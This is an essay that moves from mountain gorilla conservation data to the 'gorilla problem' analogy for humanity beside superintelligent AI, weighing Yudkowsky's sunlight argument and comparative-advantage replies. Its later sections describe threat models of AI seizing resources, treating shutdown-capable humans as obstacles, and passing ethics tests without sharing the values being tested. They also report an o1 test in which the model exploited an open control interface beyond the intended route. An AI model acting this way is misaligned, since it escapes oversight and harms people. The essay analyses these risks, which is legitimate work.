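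Veterinarians had treated habituated gorillas 112 times: 42 times for snare wounds, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other problems. If every treated animal had died instead, the growth rate would have been 2.2%. The largest share of the difference that treatment could explain is therefore

(4.1 − 2.2) ÷ (4.1 + 0.7) ≈ 40%

If only half of them would have died without treatment, the effect of treatment is about half as large. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference mainly to protection from poachers. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, without measuring the effect of protection directly. Chance explained little of the difference, and neither food supply nor group size clearly affected how well females in habituated groups bred.

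Nobody assigned groups to the two kinds of care at random, so some of the difference may come from where the groups lived. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* notes that vegetation may also affect growth. But the pattern was much the same in the next census. The monitored groups grew from 352 gorillas in 2010 to 418 in 2016, although 39 gorillas left for unmonitored groups and only two joined from them. Adding back the net loss of 37 gives 455, or growth of about 4.4% a year, the rate Hickey and colleagues report.

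The trend in the unmonitored groups depends on which sweeps are compared. Comparing the single sweep of 2010 with both later sweeps combined gives growth of 5.1% a year, but the later total came from twice as much searching. Comparing it with either later sweep alone gives a decline of 1.4% or 2.0% a year, after Hickey and colleagues adjusted for newcomers. Some of the gorillas outside the guarded groups may therefore be there only because the guarded groups produced a surplus.

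This care takes many people. At the time of the 2011 study, the Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. That is at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas. The staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year.

### Who pays, and why

Tourism pays for much of this work. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million, or roughly $400 each. Gorilla tourism also brings income, jobs and infrastructure to communities around Bwindi, according to The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026). This gives governments, and some people who might otherwise set snares, a financial reason to keep gorillas alive.

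Charities also contribute money, which Robbins and colleagues describe as especially important during armed conflict. Scientific interest helped create both sources of income. Dian Fossey set up a research station in the Virungas in 1967, and habituating gorillas for research prepared the way for tourism. Researchers' findings also drew international attention to the population in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it was at its smallest.

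The same visits can make gorillas ill. Veterinarians recorded 17 outbreaks of respiratory disease in habituated groups, affecting more than 245 gorillas. Sixteen habituated gorillas died of respiratory disease during the study, though nobody knows whether they caught it from people. Visitors were supposed to stay at least seven metres away, which is difficult in dense vegetation when a gorilla approaches. An assessment based on 250 respondents in Uganda and Rwanda found gaps in the enforcement of visitor rules and in staff training, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

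Few other apes could attract this level of care. Robbins and colleagues expect extreme conservation to be most practical for small populations that live on the ground, range over small areas and are easy to find. Orangutans are hard to protect this way because they live in trees, mostly alone, across a much larger area. Mitani and colleagues report that conservationists spent more than $1 billion on orangutans between 2000 and 2019. All three orangutan species are still declining. Mitani and colleagues also doubt that tourism would work in most protected areas.

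### People whom the parks removed

Other people lost their homes to the parks. In the 1970s the authorities forced the Batwa, an Indigenous people, out of the new Kahuzi-Biega National Park in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Batwa received no land titles or financial compensation. Uganda likewise removed Batwa from Bwindi and nearby Mgahinga when it made those forests national parks in 1991.

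After repeated broken promises of land, groups of Batwa returned to Kahuzi-Biega in October 2018 and built houses, farms, churches and schools. Park guards and soldiers tried to drive them out again and committed human rights abuses. An armed group of Batwa attacked a patrol post in August 2019, and a guard died.

Simpson, Titeca and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to measure the loss of tree cover, in a study that Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe summarises. Between 2019 and 2022, the area that Batwa continued to occupy lost 1,602 hectares. A second area lost 536 hectares, nearly all of it in 2019, before the Batwa who had settled there left. A third area, to which no Batwa returned, lost only 22 hectares.

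The Batwa's return preceded a sharp rise in clearing, but fieldwork between 2019 and 2024 suggests that they were minor participants in it. Demand for charcoal and timber came from the nearby cities of Goma and Bukavu. Some Batwa chiefs sold access to the forest, traders organised transport, and soldiers, armed groups and officials took a share. The eviction had benefited the park's gorillas, but it also left the Batwa with few other ways to make a living, which later contributed to the loss of the gorillas' forest.

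Batwa at Bwindi now help choose trees to plant outside the park for medicine, firewood and timber, so that people have less need to cut trees inside it, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026). The planting may reduce pressure on the gorillas, but it does not return the forest to the Batwa.

### Protection in wartime

Only one mountain gorilla died because of the fighting in Rwanda's civil war and genocide of 1990 to 1994. Mitani and colleagues report from their experience there that both sides stayed away from places where gorillas lived. They think this was probably because the winner would receive the tourism revenue. It also helped that people around the Virungas have not traditionally eaten gorillas.

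Neither safeguard is complete. Militias shot 15 habituated gorillas during the decades that Robbins and colleagues studied. The work is also dangerous for rangers, more than 170 of whom died protecting mountain gorillas and their habitat in the 20 years to 2018, according to NRDC.

In Maiko, fighting near the town of Walikale prevented patrols in January 2025, and insecurity stopped them in the northern sector in February and March. Patrols in the first half of the year reached squares covering only about 29% of the park. Hardly any went to the central sector, which was too remote and dangerous to patrol with the park's limited money and equipment. Even so, teams recorded 59 active camps and seven active mines.

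Poachers in uniform killed a solitary male gorilla in July, and another male was dead by early September. An armed group wounded a third gorilla in October. Armed groups that expect to govern a tourist park may see living gorillas as future income, but a group living off Maiko's forest can sell meat and minerals now and probably has little reason to wait for tourists.

War has also disrupted protection in the Virungas, where the next census is overdue because of the pandemic and regional unrest. The gorillas cross the borders of three countries, so guards in each country depend on cooperation from the other two. *International cooperation and conflict* (2026) recommends that the parties formally affirm or renegotiate the agreements behind this cooperation and rebuild the coalition that supported it.

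### Living outside the parks

Strindberg and colleagues surveyed western lowland gorillas and central chimpanzees and estimated that about 80% live outside protected areas. Many Bornean orangutans also live in logged forest or among plantations. These apes have no dedicated guards, so their survival depends largely on what loggers, farmers and hunters do.

Apes can adjust to people in several ways. *A review of great ape behavioural responses and their outcomes to anthropogenic landscapes* (Gilbert and Kalan, 2025) analysed 96 studies out of an initial pool of nearly 2,500. The most common disturbances were logging and the conversion of land to crops, Mongabay reports. Apes most often responded by eating crops, changing where they nested or how often they reused nests, and travelling on human-made roads and paths.

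The changes in nesting had no recorded harmful effects. Eating crops and using roads sometimes led to stress, injury or death, mostly because they brought apes into conflict with people. An ape that eats maize after losing its fruit trees depends on the farmer to tolerate it. Published studies may make coexistence look easier than it is, because researchers can't study how apes adjust in places where people have already killed them all. Mitani and colleagues note that there have been few long-term studies outside protected areas.

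Farmers' reactions vary with what they stand to lose. They tend to react less to crop-raiding orangutans where other animals do more damage, though an orangutan's size can still frighten them. In some places chimpanzees eat crops with little commercial value, so people do not regard them as pests. Elsewhere farmers chase, trap or kill them. Chimpanzees have on rare occasions killed small children, and a family that has lost a child is unlikely to accept an argument about the species' value.

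A taboo against killing or eating apes can protect them without guards, and the custom around the Virungas has helped protect gorillas there. A taboo works less well against newcomers and accidents. People who would never eat a gorilla can still kill one with a snare set for other animals. The 2015–2016 survey teams destroyed 384 snares, most of them probably meant for antelope, and found a dead gorilla in one.

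Tolerance must also be nearly universal, because apes breed so slowly that a few people can wipe out a population even if hundreds of households leave it alone.

Apes and people are more likely to coexist where local people control the forest and gain from keeping it. WCS reports that surveys found 3,815 Grauer's gorillas, almost 60% of the world total, in Kahuzi-Biega National Park and the adjoining Oku community forests. Many of them live outside the park in areas that have benefited from community-managed forest, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC*. Despite the war, gorilla numbers have stayed fairly stable in Oku and at Nkuba, another community-run area.

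In August 2025 the provincial government of North Kivu granted residents legal rights to four more community forests in the Usala corridor, between Maiko and the Tayna reserve. The communities and their partners had spent 18 months obtaining consent village by village. Isolation probably helped keep this forest intact, since its main village is a seven-day walk from the partners' base, but migrants and mining now threaten it.

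Such arrangements are much less feasible on large plantations. Rachel Ikemeh, a conservationist who was not involved in Gilbert and Kalan's review, told Mongabay that primate conservation and industrial-scale operations cannot coexist in the same landscape over the long term. Some apes may survive for years in the remaining patches of forest, but that doesn't show they can replace their losses there.

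### Sanctuaries and zoos

Zoos and sanctuaries can keep apes alive when the animals have no habitat of their own. Zoo apes depend on people for food, space and mates. Most sanctuaries in Africa and Asia care for orphans taken from hunters and traders, and releasing these animals is slow and still requires a suitable forest.

At the end of 2024, conservationists moved four female Grauer's gorillas from the GRACE sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo to Mount Tshiaberimu, in Virunga National Park. The move followed more than a decade of rehabilitation and over three years of planning, and raised the mountain's isolated population from eight to twelve. The females joined a wild male, and one of them, Lulingu, gave birth on 21 May 2026, according to Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth* (2026).

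The project partners say the transfer cut this population's risk of extinction to less than 1%. That seems optimistic for a dozen gorillas in a region at war, but without newcomers the group would probably have died out eventually.

### A recovery inside fixed boundaries

The Virunga gorillas may be approaching the number their forest can support over time. In the 1990s the researcher Alastair McNeilage estimated that the forest would reach this limit, called its carrying capacity, once there were more than about 600 gorillas. The population has since passed that number, but researchers have found no sign of a food shortage.

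Conflict between gorilla groups has slowed population growth. Around Fossey's old research station, three very large groups began to split in 2006 as young males challenged ageing leaders. Within a few years the density of groups had tripled, and neighbouring ranges eventually overlapped 11 times as much. Groups and solitary males met three times as often, and the rate at which males killed infants rose 4.5-fold. These killings accounted for 57% of the slowdown in growth between 2000 and 2017. Females also changed groups more often, and a female that moved once between births waited seven and a half months longer for her next infant.

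The park boundary may not be the only cause, since the new groups were slow to spread even into neighbouring forest. More land could still relieve the pressure, and Rwanda has committed to restoring some of the parkland that became farmland between the 1950s and 1970s.

The IUCN's Green Status measures how close a species is to full recovery across its former range. A score of 100% would mean viable populations performing their ecological role throughout that range. Mountain gorillas score 25% and Grauer's gorillas 15%, according to Senckenberg. The scores are low partly because intensive protection came late. In the Virungas, it began when about 250 gorillas remained and farmers had cleared much of the lower forest. The assessors also warn that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if protection ended.

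People decide where that protection applies and which groups tourists may visit. Robbins and colleagues recommend leaving some groups unhabituated to reduce the risk from human diseases, even though habituated groups have grown faster. Gorillas can affect these arrangements only through their behavior, such as fleeing, charging or walking out of the park. When gorillas try to leave the park at Mount Tshiaberimu, residents alert the guards, who drive the animals back.

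## The argument from the apes to a human niche beside AI

Mountain gorillas have recovered because people guard them, and their numbers could fall again if people stopped. The best-known comparison between the great apes and humans beside AI starts from this kind of dependence.

### The gorilla problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass humans in general intelligence. He wrote that the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book (2014) applied the comparison to many animal species. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom sometimes contrasts humans, who dominate the planet, with gorillas at the edge of annihilation.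 That description is too bleak for the western gorilla, which still numbers in the hundreds of thousands, but its fate does depend on humans.

Stuart Russell later named this the gorilla problem. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell applies the same idea to chimpanzees in his IEEE Spectrum essay *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which answers the writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly had argued that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this is little comfort to them. An AI could likewise dominate people without surpassing them in every ability.

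The gorilla problem concerns control, so the apes' survival does not refute it. The Virunga gorillas have more than doubled in number, but they still depend on what people decide. Not all apes have survived because people chose to allow it. Governments and charities chose to keep the Virunga gorillas alive, but nobody had made such a choice about the orangutans in the interior of Borneo a thousand years ago. People left those orangutans alone because few people lived there and they lacked the tools to clear much forest. Such neglect can end without anyone deciding that the apes should no longer survive.

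A later version of the comparison, in a reader's comment on *The Problem* (2025), deals with this. *The Problem* is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI. The commenter argued that people had what they considered better uses for the land where apes and monkeys lived, and never set out to destroy the animals' habitats, but that the animals' needs hardly slowed people down until they had taken about 96% of everything. The commenter also warned against assuming that an AI would be at least as kind as people have been.

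The 96% figure is given without a source, and it does not match the record for great apes in general. By one estimate, the Tapanuli orangutan has lost 97.5% of its range since the 1890s, but well over half of Borneo's 1973 rainforest was still standing in 2010. The argument does not depend on the figure, which is rhetorical.

### Four premises

*Against most AI risk analogies*, an essay that lists many such comparisons, objects that writers often choose them selectively. Someone who wanted a happier ending could compare humans to golden retrievers. The way to meet this objection is to write the comparison out as an argument, so that each step can stand or fall on its own evidence:

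1. Apes lasted where people could not or did not exploit their habitat.
2. New technology and new demand ended that, without any hostility towards apes.
3. Advanced AI would keep widening the range of things it can use.
4. Nothing else would hold it back.

If all four premises hold, and humans beside AI are in the apes' position, then a human niche that depends on neglect would be temporary. Premise 4 excludes trade, kindness and every other restraint, so the argument doesn't apply to a niche that depends on one of those.

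Neglect has a simple economic form. Someone with no other reason to spare a place will take it when

value of what the place yields − cost of taking it > 0

Suppose a hectare of peat swamp would yield $2,000 worth of palm oil and cost $3,000 to drain and plant. A company that cares only about profit leaves it alone. If the price of palm oil doubles, or a new machine cuts the cost to $1,000, the same company drains it, even if its managers feel the same about orangutans as before or have never thought about them.

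### Whether neglect kept the apes alive

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. People lived in West African rainforest about 150,000 years ago, and people at Niah Cave ate orangutans long before anyone farmed on Borneo. Apes survived in some forests that people used, as long as those people were few, poorly equipped or busy with something else. The premise has to be that people took too little to wipe the apes out, and because apes breed so slowly, even a little could be too much.

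Under the corrected premise, neglect is a matter of degree. People and AI systems could share a region for a long time if the AI took little that people needed. Data centres already operate near towns without driving residents away. But the apes' history doesn't show how much a human community could lose before it failed, because humans breed faster than apes, move more easily and can change how they live.

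Some apes have also survived because people were present. The primatologist Andrew Marshall told Sherburne he is "quite sure" that ape populations at several research sites would have disappeared without the researchers and their staff. The Bateke people in the Democratic Republic of Congo have set up their own association to protect bonobos, hoping to attract ecotourists and international donors, according to CNRS News' *Great apes great neighbors*. Hockings (2015), in *Apes in the Anthropocene*, argues that conservationists can learn how to keep other wild populations alive from apes in heavily altered landscapes, because these apes show how far ape behaviour can adjust.

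Given these cases, premise 1 holds only for most of the apes' past and part of their present. The cases don't weaken the conclusion, which concerns only niches that depend on neglect. The apes at a research station are no longer protected by neglect, if they ever were, and now have a different kind of protection.

### What ended it

Borneo offers the clearest sequence of events for premise 2. Better weapons let hunters reach the canopy, iron tools made large-scale clearing practical, and roads and plantations followed. Each removed a different obstacle to using the forest. Peace among the stronger party's members can also end neglect, even without new technology or demand. When colonial governments suppressed headhunting, hunters could safely enter forests they had avoided out of fear.

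Researchers quoted in Pacific Standard's *What’s Behind the Impending Primate Mass Extinction* blame local and global market demand for the spread of industrial farming, cattle ranching, logging, drilling, mining, dams and roads into primate habitat. Mining shows that a new use for habitat can appear suddenly. The title of USC Dornsife's *How cellphones are killing gorillas, and other threats to apes* refers to the mining of tantalum, a metal used in phones that miners dig out of eastern Congo as an ore called coltan. The ore was worth little until manufacturers wanted small electronic parts. The miners who came for it hunted gorillas for meat, though the people who bought the phones had nothing against gorillas.

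The claim that hostility played little part holds up fairly well, but the commenter's story about land leaves out much of what happened. In the interviews from Kalimantan, conflict accounted for only about a fifth of the killings. Nearly half were for food, and those hunters were neither hostile nor indifferent, since they wanted the animal itself. Most of the orangutans that Borneo lost between 1999 and 2015 had also lived in forest that was still standing.

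Nobody expects AI systems to hunt people for food, so only the part of the apes' decline caused by forest clearing, roads and accidental harm carries over to AI. Counting the total decline therefore exaggerates the support that the apes' history gives to premise 2.

Land that people have used can also become neglected again, as may have happened during the long gap in settlement in Gabon's middle Ogooué valley. Apes could have recovered there only if some had survived nearby, and the neglect lasted only until people had a use for the valley again.

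### Whether AI would keep widening what it uses

The apes' history offers a single case, that of humans, of a species coming to use more of the world, which is thin evidence for what AI would do. Even humans did not take more of everything. On Borneo, settled rice farmers hunted less than the nomads did, although farming later led to more clearing. New technology can reduce one pressure on a weaker species while adding a greater one.

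The case for premise 3 therefore has to come from reasoning about AI. MIRI argues that power, influence and resources help with most goals. More computers, for example, can help an AI prove theorems, cure diseases or win wars. On this view, a capable AI would seek energy and materials whatever its final aim, and it would treat a person in its way much like any other obstacle.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026), and the International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Companies and their customers are driving this growth, so it is little evidence of what AI systems would want for themselves. But it shows that machines' energy use can grow quickly even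 when nobody intends to displace anyone.

Premise 3 also holds only if people let development continue. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers needed to halt the most advanced AI projects. Unlike apes, which had no say in the invention of tools such as the chainsaw, people still decide what AI developers may build.

If people keep the power to shut AI systems down, those systems may have a reason not to ignore them. MIRI points out that being shut down would prevent an AI from reaching almost any goal, so a capable AI with goals of its own would treat people who could shut it down as an obstacle. Loggers have no such reason to worry about orangutans. Humans might be too dangerous for an AI to ignore at first, and by the time they were harmless, the AI might have found a use for their resources.

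### Losing a niche without competing for it

People need food, clean water and air within a narrow range of temperatures, while AI systems need electricity, chips and cooling. These different needs could reduce the risk of competitive exclusion, but that is not the only danger to people living beside AI.

The apes' losses to farming show why having different needs may not be enough to secure a niche. One party's activity can make a place unlivable for another even where their needs hardly overlap.

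Waste heat would be an example for people and AI. Nearly all the energy that a computer uses ends up as heat, and a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. Suppose machines on Earth drew power from nuclear fuel or from satellites, and released heat equal to 10% of the sunlight that the planet absorbs. Then

new temperature ÷ old temperature = 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 1.024

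With Earth's surface averaging about 288 kelvin (15°C), that is a warming of roughly 7°C, not counting any effect of melting ice or extra water vapour. The machines would take no food or farmland. They would, however, use some 200,000 times as much power as data centres did in 2025, so the example illustrates a mechanism, not a present danger.

Sunlight is different because people depend on it, through crops and the climate. An AI that captured all of it would be outcompeting people for a limiting resource, which is competitive exclusion in the strict sense. The argument about neglect applies in both cases.

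### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some people who want AI development to go faster, often called effective accelerationists, reply that the solar system is so large that no one needs to fight over Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answers them with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a hole in it.

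Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* at distance *d*, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius *d*. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, which was about $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, which Arnault does not give to anyone who asks.

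The comparison shows only that nobody has a reason to make a sacrifice just because it is small. The size of the solar system affects how rich the AI would be, but not whether the last piece of sunlight is worth having. If every other panel in the shell was worth building, the panel between the Sun and Earth presumably would be too. The peat swamp in the earlier example was different, because it was safe as long as draining it lost money, however rich the company was.

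Indiscriminate generosity would not help much either. Arnault could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times, but there are far more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77. An AI that gave up small amounts at random would be unlikely to choose Earth.

Yudkowsky also reverses the argument from size. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Crops store only about 1% of the light they receive, so growing enough food would take about 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, or about one two-thousandth of what reaches Earth. An AI could therefore keep people alive without a large solar system if it wanted to, but if it had no such wish, it would gain something, however little, by taking the light.

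The $77 may understate the price of sparing Earth, because it applies only once an AI captures all the Sun's energy. AI development is starting on Earth, where the factories, mines and power stations are, and at that stage Earth supplies nearly all of what AI can use. People who cleared land for farms generally preferred flat, fertile ground, and the apes' last strongholds include steep hills and swamps. Humans, by contrast, live on the ground that an industrial civilisation would probably want first.

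The size of the solar system could still buy time. Someone with limited labour takes the best places first, and the rugged hills of Batang Toru may have sheltered orangutans for that reason. But steady growth uses up even enormous reserves quickly. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, which sounds inexhaustible, yet it takes only 31 doublings to get from one to the other:

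log₂(2.2 billion) ≈ 31

On the agency's projection, data centres' electricity use would double in a little under five years. At that pace, 31 doublings would take about 150 years. They would take longer if growth slowed, and less time if more capable AI sped it up.

### No concern at all

Yudkowsky says plainly that the conclusion applies to superintelligences that don't care about people. An AI would give up so little by sparing humans that a very weak preference for their survival might be enough, so critics of the argument don't have to imagine an AI that loves humanity.

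There is some reason to expect AI systems to have a trace of human feeling. Russell told CNN in 2023 that language models learn by imitating text written by people with purposes, and that this naturally produces systems with similar kinds of goals. This would be only partly reassuring, because people feel affection for gorillas but also want palm oil, and an AI that inherited both kinds of goals might treat people as people have treated apes.

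MIRI thinks that even this much resemblance may not survive. It compares training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but gave humans a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. Training could similarly produce an AI whose goals match human values while it is weak but diverge from them once it has more options. An AI could also pass an ethics test without holding the values being tested. These are reasons to doubt an AI's concern, but the sunlight argument requires that concern to be exactly zero, and they do not show that it would be.

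### Unlimited appetite

The second assumption is that at least one AI would want all the sunlight rather than be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky offers several reasons, the simplest being that AI companies want systems that work hard on difficult problems, so they keep the ones that do. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

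Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as an early sign. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left a control interface open on the host machine. It tried to repair the broken program, then launched a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text.

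This is good evidence that the model persists at a task but weaker evidence that it would seek resources without limit, since a system can pursue a limited goal relentlessly and then stop. The model did not go on to collect more computers after it had the text. The chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, contests every pawn but pursues nothing beyond the board.

Yudkowsky's two deeper reasons are meant to close this gap. The first is that an AI that wanted only a good-enough result might build a successor that wanted the best possible one, because the successor would also deliver a good-enough result. But the first AI could equally do the job itself and stop. The second reason is stronger. Training may leave an AI with many separate goals, and if just one of them can always be met slightly better with more energy, the AI has a use for all of the Sun's energy.

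Diminishing returns do not remove this problem on their own. Suppose each extra unit of energy halves the distance between an AI and complete satisfaction. It is 50% satisfied after one unit, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, but it never reaches 100%, so it always gains something from the next unit. After 30 units, however, everything still to be gained is worth less than a billionth of the total. At that point almost any effort or risk would outweigh the benefit of taking more. The sunlight argument therefore applies to such an AI only if it could take people's share with almost no effort or risk. Otherwise, the AI would leave people alone.

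Developers could also try to avoid open-ended goals altogether. Another reader who responded to MIRI cited the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services, each with short-term, tool-like tasks. The reader expected MIRI to object that such systems would be too weak to defend people against more ambitious AI, but thought this objection was probably wrong.

A human niche beside AI would require restraint from nearly every AI system. A few hunters can wipe out orangutans even if hundreds of households leave them alone. Similarly, a thousand AI systems that took little sunlight would not protect Earth's share from one that tried to take all of it, unless they were willing and able to stop that system.

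## Whether usefulness or concern could secure the niche

An AI that could use people's land and sunlight might still leave both to them, either because it gained more by trading with people or because it cared what happened to them. The case for usefulness comes mainly from economics, while the case for concern rests partly on the fact that people have protected some great apes.

### Comparative advantage

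Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. This idea, called comparative advantage, goes back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
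|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both products. In the time it takes each country to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog therefore benefits both countries, as does the price of two buns here.

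The calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone. It leaves out a third option, which is to take the other party's land. A stronger party that cares only about its own gain will do that when

value of what the land yields − cost of taking it > gain from trading with the people on it

Suppose a worker produces 5 units a day on land that would yield an AI 50. The two could still trade, and both would be better off than if they ignored each other. But even if the AI got all 5 units and gave nothing in return, it would gain more by taking the land, unless taking it used up at least 45 units a day.

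Yudkowsky argues that when Europeans settled the Americas, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. Colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations and still took most of their territory, so even a long trading relationship does not guarantee that a people will keep its land.

People would also have to offer something that an AI couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources. Yudkowsky compares buying Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence with selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a single cookie for $77. Arnault might want the cookie very much, but he can buy one in a shop for much less. To trade for their sunlight, people would have to turn it into something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make from the same light.

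### Work for people when AI is better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could still have well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. He first made the argument in 2024 and republished it with clarifications in 2026 as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that people would have work if something limited the amount of AI without limiting the number of people. His main candidate is computing power, which AI needs and human brains do not.

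In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The most valuable arrangement is

AI as engineer + human as doctor = $2,000 + $200 = $2,200

If the AI saw the patient instead, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever the doctor could produce in another job, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. The doctor therefore keeps the work even though the AI would be five times as productive at it.

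Smith thinks cheaper computing would not change this. A richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for an ordinary doctor's appointment would still mean giving up one of those uses. If output per person reached $10 million a year, patients would pay a human doctor $2,000 with little hesitation.

Smith says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because people and AI both need energy. If energy were the only limit on AI, its owners could bid up its price until other people could not afford food. Smith doubts that energy is the only limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that other things limit the supply of chips. But in the 2026 version Smith calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

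In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman disputes the original argument from comparative advantage. A patient may refuse a human surgeon at any price if an AI surgeon has a better success rate. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and the jobs left for people may change faster than people can retrain.

Newman's objection about materials is harder to answer. Suppose an AI can turn a block of metal into a part worth $180, while a person can turn it into one worth $90. If AI users bid the price of the metal up to $100, the person loses $10 on every part, even if they work for nothing. The same applies to land, electricity and any other input that AI uses better.

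Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, by taxing AI owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. Newman points out that this is no longer an economic argument. People would keep their place because governments protect them, and that protection depends on concern for them or on voters' power.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that even if comparative advantage ensures that some human work keeps some value, it does not determine how many jobs there are, what they pay or who receives the gains. Smith's case is therefore best read as describing one favourable economy, in which AI is scarce, people can afford what they need to live, and humans still own the AI. One of his worries is that AI will come to own itself.

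### The horse's upkeep

Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars and lorries arrived, but this did not save most of them. If a horse earned $8 a day and cost $10 a day to keep, its owner lost money, even if pulling was the work that suited it best. Ricardo's arithmetic leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive because it assumes that they all go on existing.

According to Smith, horses became too expensive because they took up urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both were worth more in other uses once motor vehicles were available. Food was not the cause, since calories became cheaper over time.

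*On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. It warns that wages for much human work could likewise fall below what a person needs to live on. People would then need income from a source other than work.

Some people whose labour became worthless could still live on income from land or shares, which people can own and horses could not. But this protects a landowner only while AI systems, or whoever controls them, respect property. A party that could profit by taking the land would need a reason other than profit to keep paying rent on it.

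### Why people don't trade with ants

Humans don't trade with ants, and people who doubt that AI would trade with humans often cite this. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they misidentify the obstacle to trade. Ants could do many things that people would value, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing away other insects and repairing cracks that are hard to reach. People can't take most of these services by force, since killing the ants wouldn't get the pipes cleaned.

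Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria's floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if the food is sugar. Paying the colony $5 worth of food a day should make the work more attractive than foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and Grace guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. An ant colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour.

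The deal fails because nobody can propose it to the ants. They may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a large enough difference in power rules out trade. But she concedes that ants can do things people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything people can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. Grace expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it could do every human job.

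One of her suggested bargains requires no skill from the weaker party. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off than if people put down poison. A similar offer from AI might save human lives, but it would not preserve a human niche, because the bargain requires the weaker party to give up its place.

### What apes had to offer

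People have long found apes useful, mostly in ways that harmed them. Hunters wanted meat, traders wanted infants, and some people wanted body parts for medicine. Hunters can take all of these by force, unlike the services of Grace's ants, so an ape is worse off being useful in this way than being useless.

Gorilla tourism is the clearest case of people gaining more from living apes than from dead ones. Unlike Arnault's cookie, the gorillas have no close substitute, because travellers can't meet wild mountain gorillas anywhere else.

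Mountain gorillas did not get this position by bargaining, and they can't use it to ask for more land. It is also rare, since they make up roughly one in 900 of the world's great apes, and Mitani and colleagues doubt that tourism would work in most of the places where the rest live.

Gorilla tourism earns money only because visitors admire gorillas or are curious about them. A park official who sees the animals only as a source of revenue has reason to protect them, but would have little reason if visitors lost interest.

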